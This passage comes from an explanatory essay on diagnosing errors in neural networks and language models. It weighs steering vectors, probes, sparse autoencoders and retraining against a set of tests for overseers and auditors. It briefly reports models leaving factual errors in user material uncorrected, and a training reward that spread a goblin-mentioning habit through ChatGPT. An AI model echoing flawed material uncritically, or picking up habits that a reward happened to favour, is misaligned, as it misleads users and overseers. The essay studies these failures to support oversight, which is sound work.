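Steering the model and adjusting its final scores had nearly the same net gain, but they changed different numbers of decisions to other wrong options. That difference is not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that steering is more precise. The similar gains matter more for diagnosis. The scores are adjusted after the model has processed the request, so the adjustment cannot have fixed any earlier step. Because it corrected almost as many decisions as steering did, the number of corrections is not evidence that steering fixed an earlier step.

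Some models improved even when the steering vector had no meaningful direction. On Phi-3.5-mini, a random vector and the reverse of the calculated vector each had a net gain of 14, though the calculated vector did much better. On Mistral-7B, the calculated vectors gained 12, their reverse gained 19 and random vectors gained 29 on average. This may be because a model that is often wrong has many errors that a disturbance could correct. Before steering, Phi-3.5-mini got slightly more than half of the 548 test cases wrong.

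*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes an even simpler way to get apparent repairs. The models had to decide whether one statement follows from another ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). One small Llama model answered "entailment" every time before steering and "contradiction" every time afterwards. If most of the correct answers in a test were "contradiction", that change would look like a large improvement in reasoning. In other cases, steering only made the model produce its answer in the required format.

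### When the information is there but the answer is still wrong

The studies so far start with an edit that corrects the answer, then examine whether it identifies the failure. Another approach is to first find the relevant information inside the model, then try to use it for a repair. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier of activations like the ones that supply CCE's concept directions. If a probe detects danger in a case where the model's answer misses it, the problem may seem to lie in how the model uses that information.

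Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical triage in *Interpretability without actionability*, with 400 messages and notes about patients. Doctors judged that 144 of them contained a hazard that needed action. Qwen 2.5 7B recommended urgent action for 65 of the 144. Yet a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. The AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random hazardous case higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50%.

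The reported gap of 53 percentage points between this figure and the model's 45% detection rate means little, because the two numbers measure different things. Accuracy is a fairer comparison, and the gap there is still large. The probe classified about 96% of cases correctly, while the model answered 281 of the 400 (70%) correctly.

They then tried several kinds of edit to correct the missed hazards. One used a second model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can strengthen or weaken. The results for Steerling-8B cover only the cases that doctors wrote.

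| Model and edit | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to high values from correct detections | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, 20 hazard features from a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering at strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
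| Qwen, random direction at strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering at strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The first row shows what Basu and colleagues call the best-performing setting for the hazard concepts, which switches those concepts off. If the model had missed hazards because these concepts were too weak, switching them off should have made matters worse. Random concepts corrected more misses than the hazard concepts did, but the difference was not significant.

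The results of the random edits look much like those of asking the model again. Steerling originally detected 47 of the 132 hazards in these cases, or 36%. After the random edit, it detected 31% of the hazards it had missed and 38% of those it had caught. If it had answered every case independently of its first answer, both figures would be close to 36%. The researchers had generated the original answers with random sampling, so some might have changed on a second run without any edit.

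More than 99.9% of the concepts' activations were below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so there was little signal to use. The concepts chosen for steering had nearly the same average activation in hazards the model caught (0.053) as in those it missed (0.051). Giving concepts readable names does not ensure that the model's answers depend on those concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, ideally with only a few active at a time so that each has a clear meaning. Basu and colleagues found 3,695 features statistically associated with hazards, but setting the top 20 to their levels in correct detections changed none of the model's answers. They suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. The autoencoder may also have been too poor for the test to be informative, since they trained it on only the 400 cases and an average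 of 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active for each token. If the information about hazards was spread over thousands of features, adjusting 20 would have left most of it unchanged.

The most successful edit added the difference between Qwen's average activations for hazards it caught and for hazards it missed. At ten times the basic strength, it corrected 19 of 79 misses and lost 4 of 65 correct detections. The researchers didn't test a random direction at that strength, but at half that strength a random direction corrected 3 misses and lost 9 correct detections, so the choice of direction probably mattered. They calculated the edit's direction from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, which may overstate its success. The counts also leave out harmless messages that the steered model might have started to treat as urgent.

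### How far the triage results can be trusted

The triage study shows that these particular edits worked badly, but it is less clear how many real errors there were to correct. A program classified the answers by searching for phrases such as "call your doctor", and missed others such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". When Basu and colleagues improved the program, Qwen's detections rose from 65 to 105 of 144, so about 40 of the 79 hazards counted as missed had probably been detected. The researchers say that the program's mistakes don't bias the estimates because it scored the answers both with and without steering. But an edit that only changed an answer's wording could still count as a correction.

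The probe's task may also have been easier than the model's. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients' records. Simply labelling every doctor-written case hazardous and the rest harmless would give an AUROC of 83%. The probe scored 96% even at the earliest layer, where the model has done very little processing. The probe may have relied partly on vocabulary and style, which would make its high score weak evidence that the model had detected the danger.

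Even a perfect probe would not show why the model's answer is wrong, because a probe can read information that the model does not use, as with the hidden bit in the state-tracking task.

### A direction for "correct" does not contain the correction

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, looked for the same gap in invented answers to trivia questions. They tested seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, on 500 questions. For each model, they trained a probe to predict whether its answer would be correct, and steered the model along the direction that separated correct answers from incorrect ones. They tried three strengths each way, and none of the 42 combinations of model and steering setting corrected any answers.

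The probes were weak, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73. In the five largest models, the probability the model gave its own answer predicted whether that answer was correct better than the probes did. Roy and colleagues also edited only one layer and one position at a time, and they accept that broader edits might work.

The edit's total failure is less surprising than it sounds. Correcting a model that names the wrong city requires the name of the right one, and a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers across hundreds of questions can't encode all of those names. The edit could help only if the model already had the right name available and something general was keeping the model from using it. The zeros are therefore little evidence about whether an edit specific to the question would have succeeded.

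Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, make a similar point about computer code. They studied diffusion language models, which write a whole passage by repeatedly filling in and revising masked tokens. Probes could tell programs that would pass their tests from programs that would fail. On one 7-billion-parameter model, they then steered towards "pass":

| Steering | Share of programs that passed |
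|---|---|
| None | 43.3% |
| Random directions, on average | 42.9% |
| Towards "pass" | 38.8% |
| Towards "fail" | 29.8% |

Steering towards "fail" did the most damage, so the direction had some connection with code quality. But one failing program might need "<" changed to "<=", while another needs a different algorithm. Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general judgment of correctness is too coarse to repair either one. An engineer could use the probe to learn that a program is probably wrong, but not to find the error.

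### Where a probe does lead to repairs

Two of the researchers on that study also found a task where reading the activations does help to correct the output. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) describes the task. Each prompt contains several nouns paired with action words, some distracting text and a question about which action belongs to one of the nouns. The pairings are random and new each time, so the model can find the answer only in the prompt.

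The probe in this task reads out a specific answer. Across 14 models, it found the right action for an average of 32% of the questions the models had got wrong, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight actions in the prompt. When the researchers changed only the noun in the question, the probe's reading changed to the matching action in nearly all of the models, so it was picking up the pairing of noun and action rather than, say, the most recent word.

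When the probe and the model disagreed, the researchers steered from the model's answer towards the probe's, without using any information about the right answer. Accuracy rose in all eight models they tested, by 17 percentage points on average and by 43 in the best case. Steering by the same amount in random directions corrected only 2% to 18% of errors. Steering towards the probe's answer also made some correct answers wrong, because the probe was sometimes wrong when the model had been right. Depending on the model, 64% to 97% of correct answers stayed correct.

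Ravulapalli and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the pessimistic results on triage and trivia, but note that their task, the place they edited and their type of direction all differed. The type of direction probably explains much of the contrast. Their direction led from one particular answer to another, so it contained the correction, which a general "correct" direction lacks.

The study also comes closer to a diagnosis than the others. On many of the errors, the activations contained the right pairing but it did not determine the output, so the model had not simply lost the information. The evidence for this comes more from the probe and the changed question than from the repair. When the researchers steered towards the known right answer instead of the probe's reading, they repaired almost every error in most of the models, but an edit that strong can put in an answer whether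 or not the model had found it. They also say they have not worked out how the later layers turn the edit into a different output.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that, across a wider range of tasks, steering tends to work better when the two sets of activations used to make the vector are more clearly separated. Detection and control are therefore related on average, but good detection does not guarantee control in a particular case.

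### Evidence from larger models

Most of these experiments used open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems. There is some evidence that the gap between the information inside a model and its behaviour persists in larger models, but very little on whether edits can close it.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) counts a tool as necessary if a model fails a question at least once in ten attempts without it. Four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters made the wrong choice about using a tool on 27% to 54% of arithmetic questions. Probes could often detect from the activations whether a tool was necessary. But near the output, the direction for "a tool is necessary" was almost perpendicular to the direction for "call a tool". The same separation appeared in much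 larger models.

In two of the smaller models, they also used the probe to force the choice. If the probe indicated that a tool was necessary, they made the model begin a tool call, and otherwise they blocked it from doing so. This cut wrong choices by 35% to 77%. The repair is practical, but it is designed to bypass the step that failed, so the model's own processing of the question could be as faulty as before.

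In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also edited the activations of gpt-oss-20b. The model moved through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, writing out its reasoning before each move. Steering the activations at the end of this reasoning produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens with those from another decision worked in at most 20.8% of cases.

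Changing the written reasoning was far more effective. The researchers added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched every time when it had given its first choice a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was above 95%. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. This shows that the model's choice depends on the text of its reasoning, but adding such a sentence would not help much to explain an error, because naming the right move could correct a bad decision whatever had caused it.

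Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. They obtained these reports by asking separate questions, so the same information may not have been active when the model chose its move. They conclude only that the failed edits did not control the move, and leave open whether the model used the information in some other way.

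The available evidence on the leading commercial models concerns their behaviour. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) examines how models respond when a user asks for a routine task on material that contains a factual error. Eight models, including some of the most advanced, did not correct the error in 19% to 90% of cases. Two internal interventions made models correct more of these errors, but the researchers tested them only on models with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

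Size alone is a poor predictor of what would happen in other models. Roy and colleagues found that their two models with about 7 billion parameters differed in when the signs of a wrong answer were easiest to detect. In one, the signs were clearest before the model had written anything, while in the other, the timing made almost no difference.

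## Tests an explanation of an error should pass before an overseer relies on it

An edit to the input or to the model's internals that corrects an answer suggests an explanation of the error, which the overseer still needs to test. The greyed photograph of a dog without snow is a good test case because we know the whole model. The model outputs "dog" when 3 × snow + 2 × shape − 1.5 is positive, and this photograph, with no snow and a shape reading of 0.4, scores −0.7. One engineer might blame the lack of snow and another the shape lost in the greying. Adding snow or restoring the shape would each correct the output, so the overseer needs other evidence to choose between the two explanations.

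### Comparing the error with cases the model gets right

An explanation should name something that differs between the cases the model gets wrong and similar cases it gets right. Otherwise it can't account for why the model failed only on some of them. An engineer can check this by collecting cases that resemble the error and sorting them by outcome. For example, among dogs without snow, this model recognises every one with a shape reading above 0.75 and misses the rest. The lack of snow can't explain the difference, because it is common to both groups.

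The same comparison can support the snow explanation for a different model. Abid and colleagues trained a network on dogs in snow, and it missed far more dogs elsewhere than in snow. If it misses a dog on a lawn, the lack of snow is a good first guess at the cause, but not a certain one, because the network also missed some dogs in snow.

The engineer should also be able to end the error by removing the named cause, and create the same error by adding that cause to correct cases. Both tests are needed because, as the crash simulations showed, what prevents a failure need not be what reproduces it. Both explanations of the greyed dog pass the first test. In the second test, greying an ordinary picture of a dog produces the error, but removing the snow from a clear picture of a dog leaves a score of +0.5 and the right answer. Removing the snow does produce the error if the dog was already grey,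 so the engineer has to specify which correct cases the explanation covers.

People tend to stop after the first half. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) asked eight machine-learning researchers and engineers to debug two kinds of error in CLIP. In one, text written on a picture overrode what the picture showed. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job towards a lower-status one. The participants could turn named components of the model's activations up or down.

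All eight corrected both kinds of error. One of them fixed the text error on the fourth attempt without recognising the problem or finding the responsible component. Seven switched off suspect components and took a corrected answer as a sign that the component had caused the error. Two boosted components that favoured the right answer, which is only another way to repair the answer. Adding the suspect component to a picture that CLIP already labelled correctly would have been a stronger test.

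### Causal relevance and causal role

Producing and removing an error by changing a component shows that the component affects the error, but may not show what the component does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call having an effect causal relevance, and what the component does its causal role. In one of their examples, briefly silencing a region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song. Sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so the disrupted song is a poor guide to what the region itself contributes.

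When researchers remove an attention head from a language model, later components can partly compensate, by different amounts for different inputs. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that the head was unimportant.

Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a component supposedly performs, then working out what an intervention should and shouldn't change. Testing the dog model on other animals in snow follows this advice. Adding snow raises the "dog" score whether the snow weight is a shortcut or a correction for glare, but only a shortcut should make the model label those animals as dogs.

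### Comparing the edit with random ones

A correcting edit should succeed more often than edits of the same size in many random directions, because a model close to its threshold may change its answer after almost any disturbance. The edit should also be no larger than the differences between real cases. Some of the steering vectors that corrected language models were dozens of times larger than those differences.

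For the greyed dog, adding 0.24 of snow corrects the output, but about 40% of random changes of the same length that keep both readings between 0 and 1 also correct it. Restoring enough of the shape takes a change of 0.36, and about 63% of random changes of that length also work. The wrong explanation (snow) therefore beats chance by more than the right one (shape). This test is useful for rejecting edits that do no better than noise, but it shouldn't be used to rank those that pass.

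### New cases, other methods and other people

An explanation found by studying one error will fit that error, so the overseer should ask for predictions about cases that weren't used to find it. Suppose an engineer collects 100 new pictures of dogs without snow, 20 of which have shape readings below 0.75. The model would miss all 100 if lack of snow were enough to cause the error, but only those 20 if the cause were lost shape. It misses only those 20.

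The new cases should not share the biases of the training data. Delzer and Bender trained a network to detect breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, whose images had different colour casts. In one version of the data, 98% of the healthy images came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous images came from the other. The network was 99% accurate on validation images with the same imbalance, but only 55% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of each combination of hospital and diagnosis. The validation set had just two images of each rare combination, too few to measure how often the network failed on them.

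An explanation should also hold when checked with a different method. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that trains one model to turn activations into text and another to turn the text back into activations. Training rewards text that allows an accurate reconstruction. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests this approach on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When training started from implausible statements, the reconstructions were nearly as accurate as usual, but 99.3% of the resulting statements were implausible. Accurate reconstruction therefore did not guarantee that the descriptions were true. Anthropic also warns that the explanations can be wrong, and tries to confirm them with independent methods.

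Some details can change between methods without undermining the explanation. Hu and colleagues note that separately trained sparse autoencoders may find different individual features that together cover much the same space. An overseer could then rely on a claim about that space, but not on a claim about a single feature.

The limits an engineer sets on the search can determine whether it returns snow or shape as the explanation, so someone other than the model's developer should choose some of the methods and test cases. That person needs to be able to query the model repeatedly, as Huang and Grote propose for people contesting a decision.

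### Correcting the cause in training

These tests all leave the model's weights unchanged. If an explanation attributes the errors to training, the most direct test is to correct the training and see whether the whole class of errors disappears. Research on concept bottleneck models shows how this differs from correcting a single output. These models score a picture for a list of named concepts, then compute the label from those scores, usually as a weighted sum.

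*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes a concept bottleneck model that classified ImageNet photographs with 72% accuracy. The model labelled a picture of a strainer "poke bonnet", a type of hat, partly because it gave the concept "a hat" a score of 2.70. Setting that score to zero corrected the label. But this didn't change the part of the network that calculates concept scores, so the model could make the same mistake on another picture of a strainer.

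In other cases, the concept scores looked right but the weights that turned them into a label were wrong. When the model mistook a grasshopper for a cricket, the researchers made "a green color" count more towards "grasshopper" and less towards "cricket". Five edits like this changed 10 weights in total. On the validation pictures, the edits corrected 38 wrong predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong, which raised accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%.

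These edits helped with more than single pictures, but they introduced almost one new error for every two they corrected. This suggests the chosen weights were at most part of the problem. The researchers report only edits that helped on these validation pictures, so the benefit on new pictures may be smaller.

Enouen and Galhotra (2025) go further in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* by changing what the model learns. A person marks the concepts the model should not use, such as the background in pictures of birds. Their method, CBDebug, then removes those concepts and retrains the model to weaken the link between them and the labels.

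Suppose there are 100 training pictures: 45 waterbirds on water, 5 waterbirds on land, 45 landbirds on land and 5 landbirds on water. CBDebug uses the model's own concept scores to estimate each picture's background. It then makes a copy of the data with the labels shuffled, so that each combination of bird and background has about 25 examples. A small classifier learns to distinguish the shuffled examples from the originals. If it gives an example a probability η of being shuffled, CBDebug gives the picture this weight:

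u = η / (1 − η)

For a waterbird on land, η is 25 / (25 + 5), or 0.83, and the weight is 5. For a waterbird on water, η is 25 / (25 + 45), or 0.36, and the weight is 0.56. After weighting, every combination counts as 25 pictures, so the background no longer helps predict the bird. CBDebug also mixes unwanted backgrounds into some of the low-weight pictures without changing their labels.

Six people marked unwanted concepts for two kinds of model on two datasets, Waterbirds and MetaShift. One kind uses patches of training images as concepts, and the other uses concepts described in words. The table shows worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the combination of label and context where it is lowest.

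| Treatment | Patches, Waterbirds | Patches, MetaShift | Words, Waterbirds | Words, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Remove concepts | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Remove, then retrain normally | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removing the concepts made the word-based models worse, perhaps because they had learned few useful concepts besides the background. An overseer who saw only this result might wrongly conclude that relying on the background had been harmless.

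Normal retraining did not fix the cause either, since the training data still linked birds to backgrounds. The word-based model's five main concepts for landbirds originally included "forest" and "tree". After removal and normal retraining, they included "bamboo" instead. With CBDebug, all five concepts described birds, such as "iridescent bill" and "hawk-like body".

Normal retraining is a useful control because it shows how much further training helps by itself. For the word-based model on Waterbirds, normal retraining improved worst-group accuracy by 7 percentage points, compared with 26 for CBDebug. The difference is good evidence that the link with backgrounds caused many of the errors. A stricter control would mark harmless concepts at random and retrain the model as CBDebug does. If that reduced the errors just as much, the improvement would not support the diagnosis.

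CBDebug's results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points for the 51.9% figure. A correction can also lower average accuracy. When a language model marked the concepts instead of a person, worst-group accuracy on a set of celebrity photographs rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. An overseer should therefore ask for both worst-group and average accuracy.

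In the dog example, retraining on dogs photographed in many places would settle what the edit left open. If the shape weight stayed at 2, the model would miss the same greyed dogs as before, and the result would not support blaming snow. If the weight rose to 5, most of these errors would disappear. That would support the claim that too much snow in the training pictures had kept the model from learning enough about shape, but not the claim that the model got the photograph wrong because the photograph lacked snow.

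### When retraining fails although the diagnosis is right

Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting networks that relied on misleading features. Their study is a good test of whether correcting a known cause removes the errors, because they knew what those features were and had created or strengthened most of the correlations themselves. In eight of their nine settings, the network trained on 800 pictures, with only 8 of each rare combination.

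The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, the type of correction that Bender and colleagues used on the fireboat classifier. A teacher judges whether each edit changed the true class or only the network's answer. If a bolder watermark makes the network answer "smiling" although the person's mouth hasn't changed, the method adds the edited picture to the training data with the label "not smiling". An edit that would be misleading as a repair can therefore still help to correct the network.

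This method had the highest average accuracy across the groups in six of the nine settings. The table shows four of them. The first three use versions of the data with one rare combination.

| Task | Misleading feature | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | Boldness of a watermark | 59.4% → 86.6% | 1.0% → 84.4% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 76.2% → 87.2% | 40.6% → 67.9% |
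| Cancerous or healthy tissue | Hospital's colour cast | 75.4% → 75.4% | 42.1% → 36.2% |
| Growth stage of ovarian follicles | Size | 72.5% → 83.9% | 48.1% → 66.7% |

The watermark result is close to what an overseer should hope for, because correcting the supposed cause removed most of the errors in the group where the network had almost always failed. The tissue result more likely means that the first method did not correct the reliance on colour than that the diagnosis was wrong. Another method, which retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group, raised average accuracy on the tissue data to 81.8%.

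The method that succeeded on the tissue images did little in several other settings. It retrained the last layer on only 32 pictures, and in most cases the network already classified all of them correctly, so it had almost nothing left to learn from them. One failed retraining is therefore weak evidence against a diagnosis. Before rejecting the diagnosis, the engineer should check whether the retraining reduced the model's reliance on the suspected feature.

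The comparison may favour counterfactual knowledge distillation because Bender helped develop it and the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. The other four methods need labels showing which pictures contain the misleading feature. When Delzer and Bender used a clustering tool to find those pictures, it sometimes picked out something else, such as a black bar across some of the tissue images. If the labels for a suspected cause are poor, an engineer may correct the wrong thing.

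### Where a signal acts and where it originates

Retraining a large model is expensive, so it helps to narrow down the possible sources of an error first. A component can strongly affect an answer by passing on a signal that began elsewhere. To distinguish such components from the signal's source, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, compare a language model before and after extra training to follow instructions. They copy a component's activations from the trained model into the original to test where the signal acts, and copy its weights to test where training may have stored it.

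The score for copying the weights of component c is:

E(c) = average of [F(original with c's trained weights) − F(original)] / [F(trained) − F(original)]

F measures how closely the activations at a chosen layer point in a direction associated with following instructions. If F is 0.2 in the original model, 0.8 in the trained model and 0.5 after the copy, E is 0.5, so copying this component's weights restores half of the difference. Sun and colleagues identified likely sources of the signal in early layers. Components in middle layers gathered it and passed it on, and later ones helped turn it into a response.

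An engineer could try the same comparison when a fault first appears between two versions of a model, though this would extend the method beyond the instruction-following experiments. The researchers selected the direction used in the score because steering along it worked, so some of the doubts about steering also apply to the score. Finding the weights that carry a fault also doesn't identify the training examples or rewards that put it there.

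### Two habits traced to training

Developers sometimes have the records needed to examine the training itself. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation into why its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often. Responses in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". They had about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest, so the personality separated the affected cases from the others very well.

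The investigators then found that, in 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward used to train this personality tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. As training went on, the words became more common at nearly the same relative rate in responses with and without the Nerdy prompt. This would explain how a reward for one style could affect the model more widely.

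OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against the habit to the prompt for its coding tool, Codex. The evidence for the diagnosis is strong, but the retraining test is incomplete because the post gives no figures for a model trained without the reward and the affected data. Retiring the Nerdy personality reduced mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4, but this only removed the setting where they were most common.

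Anthropic reports a similar investigation of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Natural language autoencoders helped researchers find training data that they identify as the cause. The account does not describe retraining the model without that data to see whether the behaviour stopped. Finding suspicious training data gives an overseer good reason to run that experiment, but is not a substitute for its result.

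### What an emergency fix can skip

Engineers can apply an emergency fix without a diagnosis, because the fix only has to reduce harm until they understand the problem. But an audit has to support conclusions about why the model failed and whether it will fail again.

| Test | Emergency fix | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| The cause separates wrong cases from similar right ones | Can skip | Required |
| Removing the cause ends the error | Required of the fix, whatever the cause | Required |
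| Adding the cause to correct cases produces the error | Can skip | Required |
| The edit beats random edits and has a natural size | Can skip if tests show little damage | Required if the edit is evidence for the diagnosis |
| The explanation predicts errors on new cases | Can skip, but the fix itself must work on new cases | Required |
| The explanation survives a change of method or investigator | Can skip | Required |
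| Correcting the cause in training removes the class of errors | Can postpone | Required for claims about training |

Engineers testing an emergency fix should include cases the model already gets right, or they will miss new errors like those the weight edits caused. They should also repeat the tests whenever the model changes, because a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning.

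An auditor who cannot have the model retrained can still reach a narrower conclusion. For the greyed dog, the other tests would support the finding that this model misses dogs in pictures without snow when their shape reading falls below 0.75. Those tests would not show whether the training pictures had too much snow or too few grey dogs, so the auditor should leave that question open.
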